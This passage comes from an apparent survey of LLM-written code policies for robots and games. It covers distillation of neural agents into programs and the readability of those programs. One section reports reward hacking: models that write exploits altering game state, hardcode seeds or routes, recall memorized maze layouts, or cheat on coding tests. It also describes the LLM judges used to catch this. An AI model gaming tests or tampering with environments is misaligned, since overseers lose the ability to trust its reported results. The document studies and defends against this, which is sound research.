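| MolmoAct2 (a VLA) | 97% | 20% | 18% |
| Graph, then π0.5 | 85% | 39% | 66% |
| Graph, then MolmoAct2 | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| Graph with its own grasping skills | 95% | 97% | 98% |

In the mixed rows, the graph moves the robot's wrist camera above the object and then hands control to the VLA. This helps a lot when objects have moved, but it makes both VLAs worse on the tasks they had already learned.

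The comparison favors the graph because the VLAs had trained on the standard arrangement, while Graph-as-Policy is built for a known workspace and receives 3D models of the objects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with CaP-X is unfair for a similar reason. The library also contains solutions to parts of the test tasks. For example, one task includes lifting a crate with two arms, and one skill does this in a fixed order at preset positions.

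Several perception skills still use a vision-language model at test time to choose between detections, so Chen and colleagues' statement that no agent is involved after deployment is true only of the agents that write the graph. The robot is also slow, averaging 67 seconds per pick-and-place against an industry standard of about 7.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the graph with ordinary Python scripts, success fell to zero. *RHO*, by contrast, got its worst programs when it forced them into behavior trees or finite state machines. The difference probably comes from the models. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. Lai and colleagues tested five fixed templates, which helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 generally did better with ordinary Python.

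### Networks that carry out the program's commands

In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a program controls a humanoid robot by sending commands to a trained neural network, which Choi and colleagues leave unchanged. The robot has to walk up to a button and press it, or lift a box off a stand. At each step, the program receives numbers such as the positions of the robot's hands and the box. It outputs ten numbers: three for walking and turning, three for the position of each hand, and one for the height of the body. The network converts these into joint movements. The program has no library of skills and receives no images. On the real robot, a motion-capture system supplies the positions.

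GPT-5.4 writes the program and revises it after seeing numerical records and selected video frames. It plays no part while the robot moves, because it couldn't keep up with the 10 or 50 commands the program issues each second. On five simulated tasks with one of the two controllers tested, the best of ten programs succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time. Choosing the best of ten matters a lot, since a single program succeeded only 44% of the time on average across the five tasks and both controllers. A neural policy trained with PPO to issue the same commands never got above 12%. Choi and colleagues didn't compare *HuGo* with a VLA, but they did compare it with a network trained on a human demonstration. *HuGo* tied with that network at pushing open a door and lost at carrying a box, 81% to 98%.

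Xu and colleagues at Tencent use a similar division in first-person shooter games. In their system, PORTAL, Qwen 2.5-32B-Coder writes a behavior tree, a common format for controlling game characters. One of their examples amounts to this:

```
selector:
    sequence: an enemy is in view -> shoot a visible enemy
    sequence: no enemy is in view -> move to an enemy's location
```

The selector tries its branches in order until one succeeds, and a sequence stops as soon as one of its steps fails. The conditions are ordinary rules, while actions such as moving can be small neural networks. A reader can see from the text when the character will shoot, but not how the network steers around a wall. The reader can also see that if an enemy is in view and the shooting step fails, the second branch fails too, leaving no other branch to try.

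In PORTAL, the language model revises the tree between games and never runs during play. PORTAL can also train a network to switch between several trees. A reader could still follow each tree, but couldn't see why the network switched from one to another.

Xu and colleagues show that repeated revision improved the time between kills, but they don't compare PORTAL with neural agents or VLAs. Although the paper's title mentions thousands of games, they show only a few, citing copyright, and say that internal tests on many more gave consistent results.

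### Finding the fault

When a program that calls neural networks fails, the most direct test is to replace a network's output with the correct one and run the program again. If the program then succeeds, the network was at fault. Fu and colleagues include a setting with perfect positions for this reason. They also trained Qwen in that setting, because camera errors can make a correct program fail and so teach the model to avoid writing that program.

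Their results give a rough idea of how many failures come from the code and how many from the networks or the physical grasp. On a real arm, the trained Qwen model failed to stack the cubes in 6 of 25 trials, and an expert's program failed in 4. If the expert's program was sound, its failures came from the networks or the grasp, and most of Qwen's probably did too. In simulation, the expert's program failed 27% of the time and Qwen's programs failed 56% of the time, which suggests about half of Qwen's failures came from its code.

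Elmaaroufi and colleagues examined 439 failures from RHO's weakest test, in which the object has been moved and a different one put in its place. The networks found the moved object with a confidence of at least 0.94. In 325 of the failures, the gripper missed the object, but the program recorded the lift as successful. The program checked the lift by having SAM 3 look for the object again, and it accepted matches to the other object or to stray pixels near the gripper at a confidence of about 0.02. The arm then moved the empty gripper to the basket and opened it. In the other 114 failures, the program used up its 12 attempts on grasps that it had tuned for the object's original position.

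Elmaaroufi and colleagues blame the program for this, not perception. That seems right because, although the network returned a bad match, it also returned a score that showed how bad the match was, and the program ignored the score. An engineer could add a minimum-score check in one line of code.

A program can also make a small network error much worse. CaP-Agent0 wrote a check that treats a cube as lifted if the average height of its marked pixels is above 0.15 meters. Suppose the cube is still on the table and SAM 3 marks 85 of its pixels, at a height of 0.03 meters, but also marks 15 pixels on a shelf at a height of 1 meter. The average is 0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.1755 meters, so the check passes. The median would still be 0.03 meters. RHO's best program for the seven tasks guards against this by using quantiles, such as the median, instead of averages. It also rejects objects of an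 implausible size and compares the outputs of two networks.

The two kinds of fault can also hide each other. In *HuGo*, many box-lifting programs moved the hands straight toward the sides of the box without first leaving room around it. The hands only brushed the box when the controller was accurate, but knocked it off the stand when the controller was off by about 4 cm. GPT-5.4 detected that the box had fallen but never traced the fall to the path of the hands. When Choi and colleagues added a short hint about the geometry, success rose from 25% to 72%.

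One button-pressing program succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but 20% on the real robot, where the controller stopped the hand a few centimeters short. GPT-5.4 identified the problem from recordings of the real robot and compensated with a readable change to the program, making it aim slightly beyond the button's surface. This raised the robot's success rate to 90% over ten trials.

Some errors can't be fixed by editing the program. Graph-as-Policy plugged in USB-C cables successfully in 121 of 130 attempts. If the first attempt fails, it tries other points within a 1 cm square, and it counts the plug as inserted only once it is more than 6 mm deep. An engineer can read and change these numbers. But shadows sometimes kept the network from detecting the socket, and the graph doesn't explain why a particular shadow did so. Small error rates also add up over a long job. When the robot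 had to fill all seven sockets, 91% of single insertions succeeded, which would give a $0.91^7 = 52\%$ chance of filling them all, and it did so in 6 of 10 runs.

When a network returns a wrong answer, the program shows where that answer was used and what the robot did because of it. How useful this is depends on how much each call does. A call that returns a position gives a number that a person can compare with the real scene, but Lai and colleagues found that programs built on such calls perform much worse when depth measurements are poor. Calling a VLA to do the grasping makes the robot much less sensitive to those errors, because the VLA corrects its movements from the camera images, but it gives no position to check. On tasks the VLA had trained for, the best programs used it to do the task in nearly every successful trial. Such a program may be little more than `vla("put the cup on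 the plate")`, which is easy to read but gives almost no information about how the robot will move.

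## Turning a trained neural agent into code

Distillation aims to replace a whole trained neural network with a program, whereas a program that calls a network leaves part of the behavior inside it. Distillation records what the network does and searches for a program that does the same, as NDPS did for racing cars. Reinforcement learning has already found a good policy, which is the hard part, so the program only has to copy it.

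The data are pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, where $o_i$ is an observation and $a_i$ is the network's action. The usual measure of a candidate program $m$ is its agreement with the network, the share of the $N$ observations on which both choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[m(o_i)=a_i\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. Measuring agreement takes little compute because it doesn't require running the program in the environment, but agreement can be a poor predictor of the program's return.

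### High agreement, no return

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the other side of a long wall with a single gap in it. The trained network moves the robot right nine times, up once through the gap, and right ten more times. The program "always move right" matches the network's action on 19 of the 20 observations, or 95%, but a robot following it misses the gap and never reaches the goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the network's return is 1 and the program's is 0.

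Low agreement between a program and the network it imitates can be harmless. In an open room with the goal ten cells to the right and ten cells up, the network might go right first, then up, while the program goes up first, then right. The program would go up at the network's first ten positions, so the two agree on only half of the network's 20 observations. Both still reach the goal in 20 moves.

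Mistakes can also compound, because each predicted action affects which states come next. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of imitation. If a program erred at random on 1% of steps and every error were fatal, it would finish a 1,000-step episode with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Most errors aren't fatal, but Zhang and colleagues' two-legged walker failed despite accurate predictions, which shows that the problem occurs in practice.

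The NDPS remedy is to query the network again in each new situation, which requires access to the network and the environment, not just a file of recordings.

### Formulas for evolved creatures

A system from November 2026 distills the neural networks of creatures in an artificial-life simulation described by Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*. The creatures live on a grid, eat grass and die when they run out of energy. Offspring inherit their parent's network with random changes. Each network has 300 weights and receives 11 numbers: the grass and the other creatures in each of four directions, the grass underfoot, and the creature's energy and age. Its output moves the creature in one of the four directions or keeps it in place.

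The distiller is a transformer, like a language model, but it has only 5.4 million parameters. Wang and colleagues generated about 450,000 random formulas and ran each one on random inputs. They then trained the transformer to recover the formula from 64 input-action pairs, using no data from real creatures.

For a new creature, the transformer writes a formula of at most 30 symbols in 0.63 seconds, or in 4.08 seconds with a wider search. On 243 successful creatures, both versions had higher average agreement than a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes per creature. Training the transformer took 28 hours on one graphics card, about as long as 37 of the genetic algorithm's runs, so the method saves time overall only for someone with many networks to distill.

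One formula, for a creature that lived for 434 time steps, is

`argmax(grass_left, grass_up, grass_right, age)`

The formula compares four of the 11 inputs: the grass values to the creature's left, above it and to its right, and its age. The creature goes left, up, right or down, depending on which of the four, in that order, is largest. With grass values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and an age of 0.5, it goes up. At age 0.8 it goes down. A young creature with no grass in those three directions also goes down, because any age above zero is larger than the three grass values, which are all zero. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test observations, or 99.4%.

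This is a striking simplification, but those 512 observations were random numbers between 0 and 1 rather than situations from the creature's life. Nearly all of them describe a creature with neighbors on all four sides, although fewer than 80 creatures share a map of 4,624 cells. A formula could do well on such inputs and still often be wrong in the situations a creature usually meets. The distillation test also doesn't measure how long a creature would survive under the formula's control, which would be the equivalent of return.

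### Programs written from recorded episodes

Language models entered this work early, with modest results. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, recorded trained agents in a maze and in small versions of two Atari games, Asterix and Space Invaders. They cut the recordings into short stretches and looked for programs in a DSL that matched every action in a stretch. They compared four methods:

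- an enumerative search, which tries the likeliest programs first
- DreamCoder, which uses a neural network to guide the search and turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions
- CodeT5, a small language model that they trained on 50,000 random programs
- CodeT5 combined with DreamCoder's reusable functions

In the maze, the two search methods could imitate stretches of the agent's behavior almost twice as long as the two methods using CodeT5 could. All four did about equally well on Asterix, and CodeT5 with reusable functions did worst on Space Invaders. No method could imitate more than about 50 steps, while full episodes could last 1,000.

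A program that reproduces only a short stretch of an agent's behavior can easily explain the agent wrongly. One of the printed programs reproduces 24 steps in the maze using only left turns and forward moves, so it would be wrong wherever the trained agent turns right. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that their explanations can be incorrect for this reason.

Language models now write far better code, but there is still very little work in which one of them turns a trained network's episodes into a complete program and someone measures that program's return. The nearest is probably ROTE, a system by Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. A language model with 16 billion parameters watches an agent for a while and writes many Python programs that might explain its behavior. ROTE then weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the observed actions:

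$$p(\lambda \mid \text{history}) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $p(\lambda)$ is the program's weight before any observations. Each correct prediction multiplies this weight by $1-\epsilon$, and each miss multiplies it by $\epsilon$ divided by the number of other actions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and six possible actions, these factors are 0.9 and 0.02. If two programs start with equal weight, one that matches all 20 observed actions ends up with $(0.9/0.02)^2 = 2{,}025$ times the weight of one that matches 18. A weighted vote among the programs then predicts the agent's next action.

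In a grid world, ROTE predicted both scripted agents and human players better than the three methods it was compared with, including a network trained to copy the agent. It predicted people about as accurately as other people did. Its programs also transferred to new maps better than the alternatives, though they were less accurate there than on the original map. In a household simulator, it predicted which tool a language-model agent would use next. None of these agents was a network trained by reinforcement learning, and Jha and colleagues tested how well the programs predicted actions, not whether they could do the chores themselves.

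More of this work has been in cognitive science, where the agents are people and animals. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch to evolve programs that predict the choices of three species in a reward-learning task. For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best hand-written models. But an earlier report on rats choosing between two options, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), found that a simple neural network still predicted the choices significantly better than the programs, which had evidently missed regularities in the rats' behavior. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates more than predictive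 fit, adding steps that human modelers typically perform.

"Distillation" has another meaning in this literature. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model puts its own knowledge into a program, with no trained agent to imitate, and improves the program by trial and error, much like the coding agents described earlier. The best programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 27 control tasks, compared with 0.656 for PPO, which was trained once on each task for at most a million steps.

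### The same actions for different reasons

A program can match a network's action on every recorded observation and still follow a different rule. Suppose a network drives a robot through mazes where every left-hand corner has a red tile. The program "turn left at a wall" might match every recorded action, although the network has learned "turn left at a red tile". The two rules would produce different actions if someone put a red tile in the middle of a corridor.

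More recordings from unusual situations would expose that difference, but other differences would survive any amount of testing. A program might contain `max(a, b)` where the network computes

$$\frac{a + b + |a-b|}{2}$$

A network that outputs the larger of two numbers could compare them and pick the larger, or it could add their sum to the distance between them and halve the result. For 3 and 5, the second calculation gives $(8+2)/2 = 5$. Both calculations always give the same answer, so no recording of the network's actions could show which one it uses.

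*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how often matching behavior recovers the right program. The study used wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule for transforming colored grids. A language model edited a correct solution to reproduce the wrong answer given by a person or an AI model. It succeeded for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors by two open reasoning models, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

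They then tested the method on 148 errors they had made by editing correct programs, so they knew the true cause of each one. With up to three edits, the method found a program that reproduced the error in 99.3% of cases, but it recovered the exact program only about two thirds of the time. In one puzzle, for example, the solver has to expand a single cell into a 3×3 square of a new color, and the wrong answer leaves the center cell unchanged. A program can produce this answer by recoloring only the background cells or by leaving out the step that fills the inside of the square. These were favorable conditions, since most of the errors were one line away from the correct solution and the search started from that solution, whereas a trained network comes with no such starting point.

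Differences between the program and the network don't matter if the program replaces the network, because only the program's own return and code count then. They are a serious problem if the network stays in control and the program is supposed to explain it. For instance, a proof that the program never steers into a wall applies to the network only where the two agree.

Learning how a network computes its actions requires looking inside it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that does this for recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. MIPS converts the network into a finite state machine, a list of states and the rules for moving between them, then looks for a formula that expresses those rules and writes it in Python.

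Suppose a network has learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If its internal activity is always close to one of two patterns, and each 1 switches it to the other pattern while each 0 doesn't change it, then the network is a two-state machine. The program `state = state XOR bit` describes it, where XOR flips the state whenever the bit is 1. A researcher can check that the program's state matches the network's at every step, which is much stronger evidence that the program describes the network than matching outputs.

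MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't, so together they solved 43. A current language model would probably do much better than GPT-4, but MIPS would still be useful because a program written from scratch doesn't show how a particular network solves the task. The main limitation is that MIPS was tested on networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, which are much simpler than playing Atari or controlling a robot.

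### Code policies as teachers

A network can also be trained to copy a program, which is useful when the program depends on information that won't be available later. Werner and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write Python policies for a robot arm. The programs needed the exact positions of objects, while the network trained to copy the programs used a camera on the arm.

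During training, the network proposes each movement. If the movement's direction is within 20 degrees of the program's, the robot carries it out and the network gets credit. Otherwise, the robot makes the program's movement and the network learns from the correction. Because the network is mostly in control, it is corrected in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

| Task | Program's success rate | Network's success rate |
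|---|---|---|
| Four simpler tasks, average | 89% | 93% |
| Putting rubbish in a bin | 94% | 72% |
| Stacking one block | 82% | 77% |
| Stacking two blocks | 62% | 25% |
| Stacking three blocks | 36% | 10% |

The network slightly outperformed its teacher on the simpler tasks but fell far behind when it had to stack several blocks.

A flawed program can still teach a network well if the network doesn't copy it too closely. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a policy for a grid task in which an agent uses a key to open a door and then fetches a box. They replaced one or two of the policy's skills with random actions and used the damaged policy to train a DQN agent. Without a teacher, the agent's return stayed near zero.

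When the agent began by learning the values of the program's actions, it did well at first, but its return fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps. When one skill was damaged, the return had recovered only to 0.4–0.7 after two million steps. Kadkol and Wong got better results by teaching the agent which situations tend to lead to success, without teaching it to prefer any action. With this method and one damaged skill, the agent usually reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Even when the program moved at random instead of heading for the box, and scored only about 0.2, the agent eventually did about as well as the others.

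The creatures in Wang and colleagues' simulation can teach one another in a similar way. One creature's network is turned into a formula, and another creature's network trains on the formula's actions. Creatures can also retrain on their own formulas. In a small world where the only formula allowed was "go where there is most grass", combining the two methods seemed to make creatures live longer. The effect disappeared in a larger world with the full range of formulas.

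## Policies that exploit the test or memorize the environment

A code policy can earn a high return without doing what its designer wanted. Four faults lead to this:

- exploiting a badly stated reward, which pays for something other than the task
- tampering with the environment, which means changing the game instead of playing it
- hardcoding facts about the test, such as the map that a particular seed produces (a seed is the number that fixes an environment's random choices)
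- recalling a published solution from the language model's training data

Reading the code exposes some of these much more easily than others.

### A hopper that stands still

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward. It earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still for the whole episode therefore earns about 1,000 points. One that hops at a meter per second earns about two points per step, but if it falls after 200 steps, it earns only about 400 in total.

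*CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses code policies to guide the early training of a neural network. Gemini 2.0 wrote five policies for Hopper, and each ran for one episode. The highest return was 1,007, about what a policy would earn by standing still. After people watched videos of the policies, the team chose one with a return of 408 because it kept hopping.

A trained network that Zhao and colleagues used as an expert averaged 3,245, far more than a robot scores by standing still. The reward ranks good hopping above standing still, but it misranks weak policies, and a language model's first attempts are usually weak. A search that starts from the standing robot may have to accept several programs that fall over and score lower before it finds one that hops well.

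### Programs that change the game

The programs in Gallego's cooperation games receive the live game object, the same data the game runs on. An automatic check rejects dangerous operations such as opening files, and a 50-step trial run catches crashes. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits. The model wrote five programs that altered the game's state directly, and all five passed both checks.

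In Cleanup, the most effective exploits raised one agent's reward 59-fold, from 17 to about 1,000. This increase was partly due to a weak baseline. When the other nine agents ran a better program, the reward without exploits was 104, and the largest gain was 9.6-fold. Some exploits also improved measures of group performance. One raised efficiency to 5.99, while the best configuration without exploits averaged 2.75. These measures had helped models repair non-exploiting programs, but here the only sign of a problem they provided was a suspiciously good result.

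The clean ordinary runs are only mildly reassuring because the model made just three revisions in each. Longer searches can find gaps in a test unprompted. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two programs scored well by keeping everything, because the scoring script never checked the size limit. Inspecting their outputs revealed the problem, and a one-line check fixed it. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that, on hard software tasks, nearly every model tested searched for the answer instead of working it out.

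### Hardcoded seeds and routes

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex removed seed-specific branches from its program for playing a first-person shooter. Early versions also used map data and hidden information about objects, while the final one works from the screen and public variables such as health and ammunition.

The program for Montezuma's Revenge kept its hardcoded route, a list of 86 macro-actions (short sequences of moves) that it replays more or less blindly for 1,769 environment steps on seed 10001. Weng acknowledges that this is not a general policy for the game.

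The replay worked because Weng had turned off sticky actions, a common feature of Atari tests that makes the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses the usual probability of 0.25. If each macro-action holds down one button, the route has 85 button changes, and the chance that none of them comes late is $0.75^{85}$, or about 1 in 40 billion. Some delays would do no harm, but a blind route can't recover from one that does.

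An invented game shows how hardcoding looks in a program. A ball enters at the top of the screen and drifts sideways for ten steps until it lands. The policy chooses the column where a basket, five columns wide, should wait. A general program calculates the landing point:

```
def target(x, drift):
    return x + 10 * drift
```

A hardcoded one stores the answers for the two training seeds:

```
def target(x, drift):
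    if x == 12 and drift == 2:
        return 32
    if x == 40 and drift == -1:
        return 30
    return x
```

Both programs catch the ball on both training seeds, since 12 + 20 = 32 and 40 − 10 = 30. If a new seed starts the ball at column 20 with a drift of 3, the ball lands at column 50. The general program puts the basket there, while the hardcoded one leaves it at column 20. A reader could find the fault without running either program, because there is no reason for column 12 to have its own rule.

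### A maze from memory

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had Gemini write a program that steers a ball through a maze to a goal. The program's observations don't include the walls, but Gemini reproduced the published maze layout, which gave the program information it was not supposed to have. Gemini had no internet access, so it must have memorized the layout from the documentation.

The result looks like hardcoding, but the facts came from the model's training data instead of from test runs, so the remedy is different. The program would still pass on a new seed that moves only the ball or the goal, because the memorized walls would still be correct.

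Recall is also harder to judge, because a remembered map is clearly a shortcut in a test of exploration, but a remembered algorithm, such as the value iteration that Gemini used on random grids, is ordinary knowledge.

### Why the search keeps these programs

A search that ranks programs by return does not account for how they achieved it. Under MLES's selection rule, with the constant from the earlier example, the top program in a pool of 16 receives 39% of parent picks. A program that reaches the top by cheating gets that share immediately. Its descendants are likely to inherit the cheat, and once they fill the top five places, they receive 92% of the picks.

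In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) measured how often coding agents write programs that exploit the test. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. Without a check for cheating, the highest raw scores from GPT-5.2-Codex exceeded 10 billion. When a second agent read each program to check for cheating, it flagged 8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one setup and 17% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models need more checking, which is plausible but rests on two models, one task and two runs of each setup.

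They also say that the check improved the results for GPT-5.2-Codex, but their table doesn't support this. The best valid score was 2.63599 with the check, and it was the same without it once they threw out every score above 3. The check also used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The crude limit was enough here because the exploits produced absurdly large scores, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

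Having few training cases makes hardcoding and lucky fits more likely to win. Suppose a search writes 200 programs, each of which succeeds on half of all seeds. The chance that any one of them passes five given seeds is 1 in 32, so about six will look perfect. With 20 seeds, the chance that even one looks perfect is about 1 in 5,000. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives the general rule. If a search picks the best of $k$ programs using $m$ test cases, the price of the selection is roughly

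$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Four times as many cases halve this error. The number of programs matters much less, because only its logarithm counts.

That rule assumes that the model wrote the programs without seeing the cases. In most systems in this field, the model sees how its program failed on a particular seed before revising it, so it can tailor the revision to that seed. The feedback can also be wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programming problems and found that even recent models often changed their code to fit these cases. A bug in a simulator could similarly mislead a model writing a policy.

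The reported score can also reflect some of this selection. In the programming competition that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent's result is its best score from up to 16 evaluations against the same frozen opponents. Each game has dozens or hundreds of opponents, so luck affects the score less than it does over five lunar landings, but a program that works well only against those opponents still gets full credit.

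### Is gaming easier to catch in code?

The best test of this claim comes from ordinary programming rather than from policies. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems, held back up to 30% of the test cases, and left the rest where the agents could read and edit them. Several language models then read and judged each solution, and people reviewed the ones that looked suspicious.

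Most judges did very well. On problems with clear right answers, the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human verdict every time. The hidden tests added little. Three solutions from Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests weren't varied enough. Some legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they missed an unusual case.

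The evidence is limited because the comparison included only 12 solutions that people had confirmed as cheating or as shortcuts. People also spot-checked only some of the unflagged solutions, so the judges may have missed others. GPT-5's only false alarm on a clear problem is also worrying for code policies, because it flagged an honest solution for containing an adjustable parameter, and nearly every controller contains several.

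These parameters can hide overfitting from a human reader as well. In the basket game, a program could consist of the single line `return 31`, which would make the basket cover columns 29 to 33 and catch the ball on both training seeds. The program has no suspicious branch, and a reader might take 31 for a sensible place to wait. The MLES lunar-lander programs, which scored much lower on new landings than in training, probably have a similar problem. The constants that set when the main engine fires might suit lunar landings in general or only the five in training, and nobody could tell which by reading them.

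Reading the code doesn't help much with the standing hopper either. Zhao and colleagues print a policy that includes a target for forward speed, but a reader can't tell from the code whether the robot will hop, stand or fall over, because that depends on the physics.

A neural policy can have all the same faults, and its weights contain no line like `if x == 12` for a reader to find. Researchers can look for signs of cheating in a network's internal activity, as *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) does for a language model that could rewrite its own tests. The paper acknowledges that removing the model's permission to edit the tests is generally simpler. Code therefore has an advantage when the fault is a stored answer, a memorized map or a line that writes to the game's state. When the fault is in a tuned constant or the reward, reading a program helps little more than inspecting a network,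 and researchers need to run either kind of policy under new conditions.

### Defenses and the evidence for them

**Running the program on new seeds** is the easiest test, and it exposed the drop in the lunar-lander scores. It works only if the agent can't use the results to revise its program. Yang and colleagues note that the *EvoPolicyGym* benchmark hides its validation feedback for this reason. Weng's final shooter program scored between 440 and 715 on ten seeds, so it doesn't depend on one lucky map. But Codex also ran ten seeds at a time while developing it, so the result would be stronger evidence if the final ten were new. New seeds can't expose the standing hopper, because it earns its 1,000 points on every seed.

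PromptPO succeeded in Point Maze on a maze that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had drawn themselves, so its success didn't depend on a memorized layout. They expect memorization to become a bigger problem as more solutions appear online, and recommend randomly generated environments. Neural policies should be tested the same way, since Rajabpour and colleagues showed with retrained networks that code policies don't necessarily generalize better.

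**Limits on what a program can read and change.** Gallego suggests giving programs a read-only view of the game, checking whether the game's state has changed after each call, or running the policy in a separate process, but tests none of these. Gallego also sees a tension, because the access that lets programs cheat also lets them plan good routes. The tension seems smaller than Gallego suggests, since planning a route requires reading the map but not changing it.

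In 568 web games, *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the information a code policy receives from the variables the scoring code reads. The policy receives only what a person could see or infer from the screen, so it can't read a face-down card. The coding agent that writes the policy can ask for missing visible information, but not for hidden information or an easier task. The agent also needs at least two successful episodes before it can count a task as completed.

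The tests themselves still had many faults. When Jiang and colleagues rebuilt 20 of the games, reports from the agents playing them raised the share of correctly implemented tasks from 65% to only 72%. One fault they looked for was a success check that fires too early, which would reward a program for a task it hadn't finished.

Removing a program's access to hidden information can also lower its score. On a simple task in the same shooter, Weng's program scored about 1.01 when it could read data about the objects. A version that used only the screen and the player's health averaged 0.94 and scored 0.29 at worst.

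Zhao and colleagues found the hopping policy by reviewing videos. Training guided by that policy went better than training without guidance, but they didn't try the top-scoring policy as a guide, so the benefit of the review itself is unknown. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the policy they chose after watching the videos only stood or tilted, and it gave no clear benefit. Video review can't help much when none of the candidates walks. People also can't watch thousands of videos, but a second measurement can partly replace watching. *Code to Control* reports distances as well as returns, which shows that its Hopper moved only 1.5 meters while earning a return of 1,155.

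Weng told Codex to simplify its program after every new best score and to keep the simpler version only if the score held up. This should remove branches that no longer do anything, but there is no comparison with runs that skipped the step. The run that produced the blind route through Montezuma's Revenge had this instruction. The route probably remained because the program needed it to score 400 on that seed. An agent that simplified the hardcoded basket program and checked it only on the two training seeds could end up with `return 31`, which passes the same test and is just as wrong on a new seed.

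## How readable and editable the programs are in practice

Researchers often describe code policies as readable but seldom test this, and even a short program can mislead its readers. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) pointed out that nobody had evaluated the claim systematically, probably because doing so takes skilled programmers and a lot of time.

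*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* includes only a light check of readability. Twenty graduate students with computer science backgrounds reviewed policies that MLES had evolved, and reported that they could understand the code and that the comments were particularly helpful. They didn't have to predict an action or find a bug, and they had no other kind of policy to compare the programs with. Their reports therefore don't establish that they understood correctly what the programs do.

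The best Car Racing program from MLES shows how easily this could happen. It finds the road in the image, steers toward the road's average position, and sets the throttle and brake. Slightly simplified, the throttle code for a moving car is:

```
throttle = 0
if abs(steering) > 0.5:
    throttle = 1 - abs(steering)         # reduce throttle in turns
else:
    throttle = min(1, throttle + 0.05)   # gradual increase on straights
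```

The program resets the throttle to zero at every step, so on a straight it never gets above 0.05. In a bend with a steering value of 0.6, the throttle is 0.4. The comments suggest the opposite pattern. The program also builds detectors for grass and curbs but never uses them. The paper's summary describes steering that adapts to the car's speed, although the steering formula uses only the image. The program drives well, but a reader who relied on the comments would get a simple prediction about the throttle wrong.

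### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so in 2025 Kohler and colleagues tried two substitutes. They used the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the work of predicting that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

These measures are fair only if every policy is in the same form. A call such as `policy.predict(s)` looks equally short whether it hides three multiplications or three thousand. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time. One of their policies for mountain car, with position $p$ and velocity $v$, becomes three scores:

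$$\begin{aligned}\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\ \text{no push} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630\\ \text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054\end{aligned}$$

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At $p=-0.5$ and $v=0.01$, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. With $v=-0.01$, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Anyone can work out these actions with a calculator, but they would need to work out several to notice that the policy roughly pushes the car the way it is already moving.

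Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to copy trained networks in 16 environments. The policies were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree, and small neural networks. Trees were easier to read than networks when judged by the time measure, but networks could be easier when judged by size.

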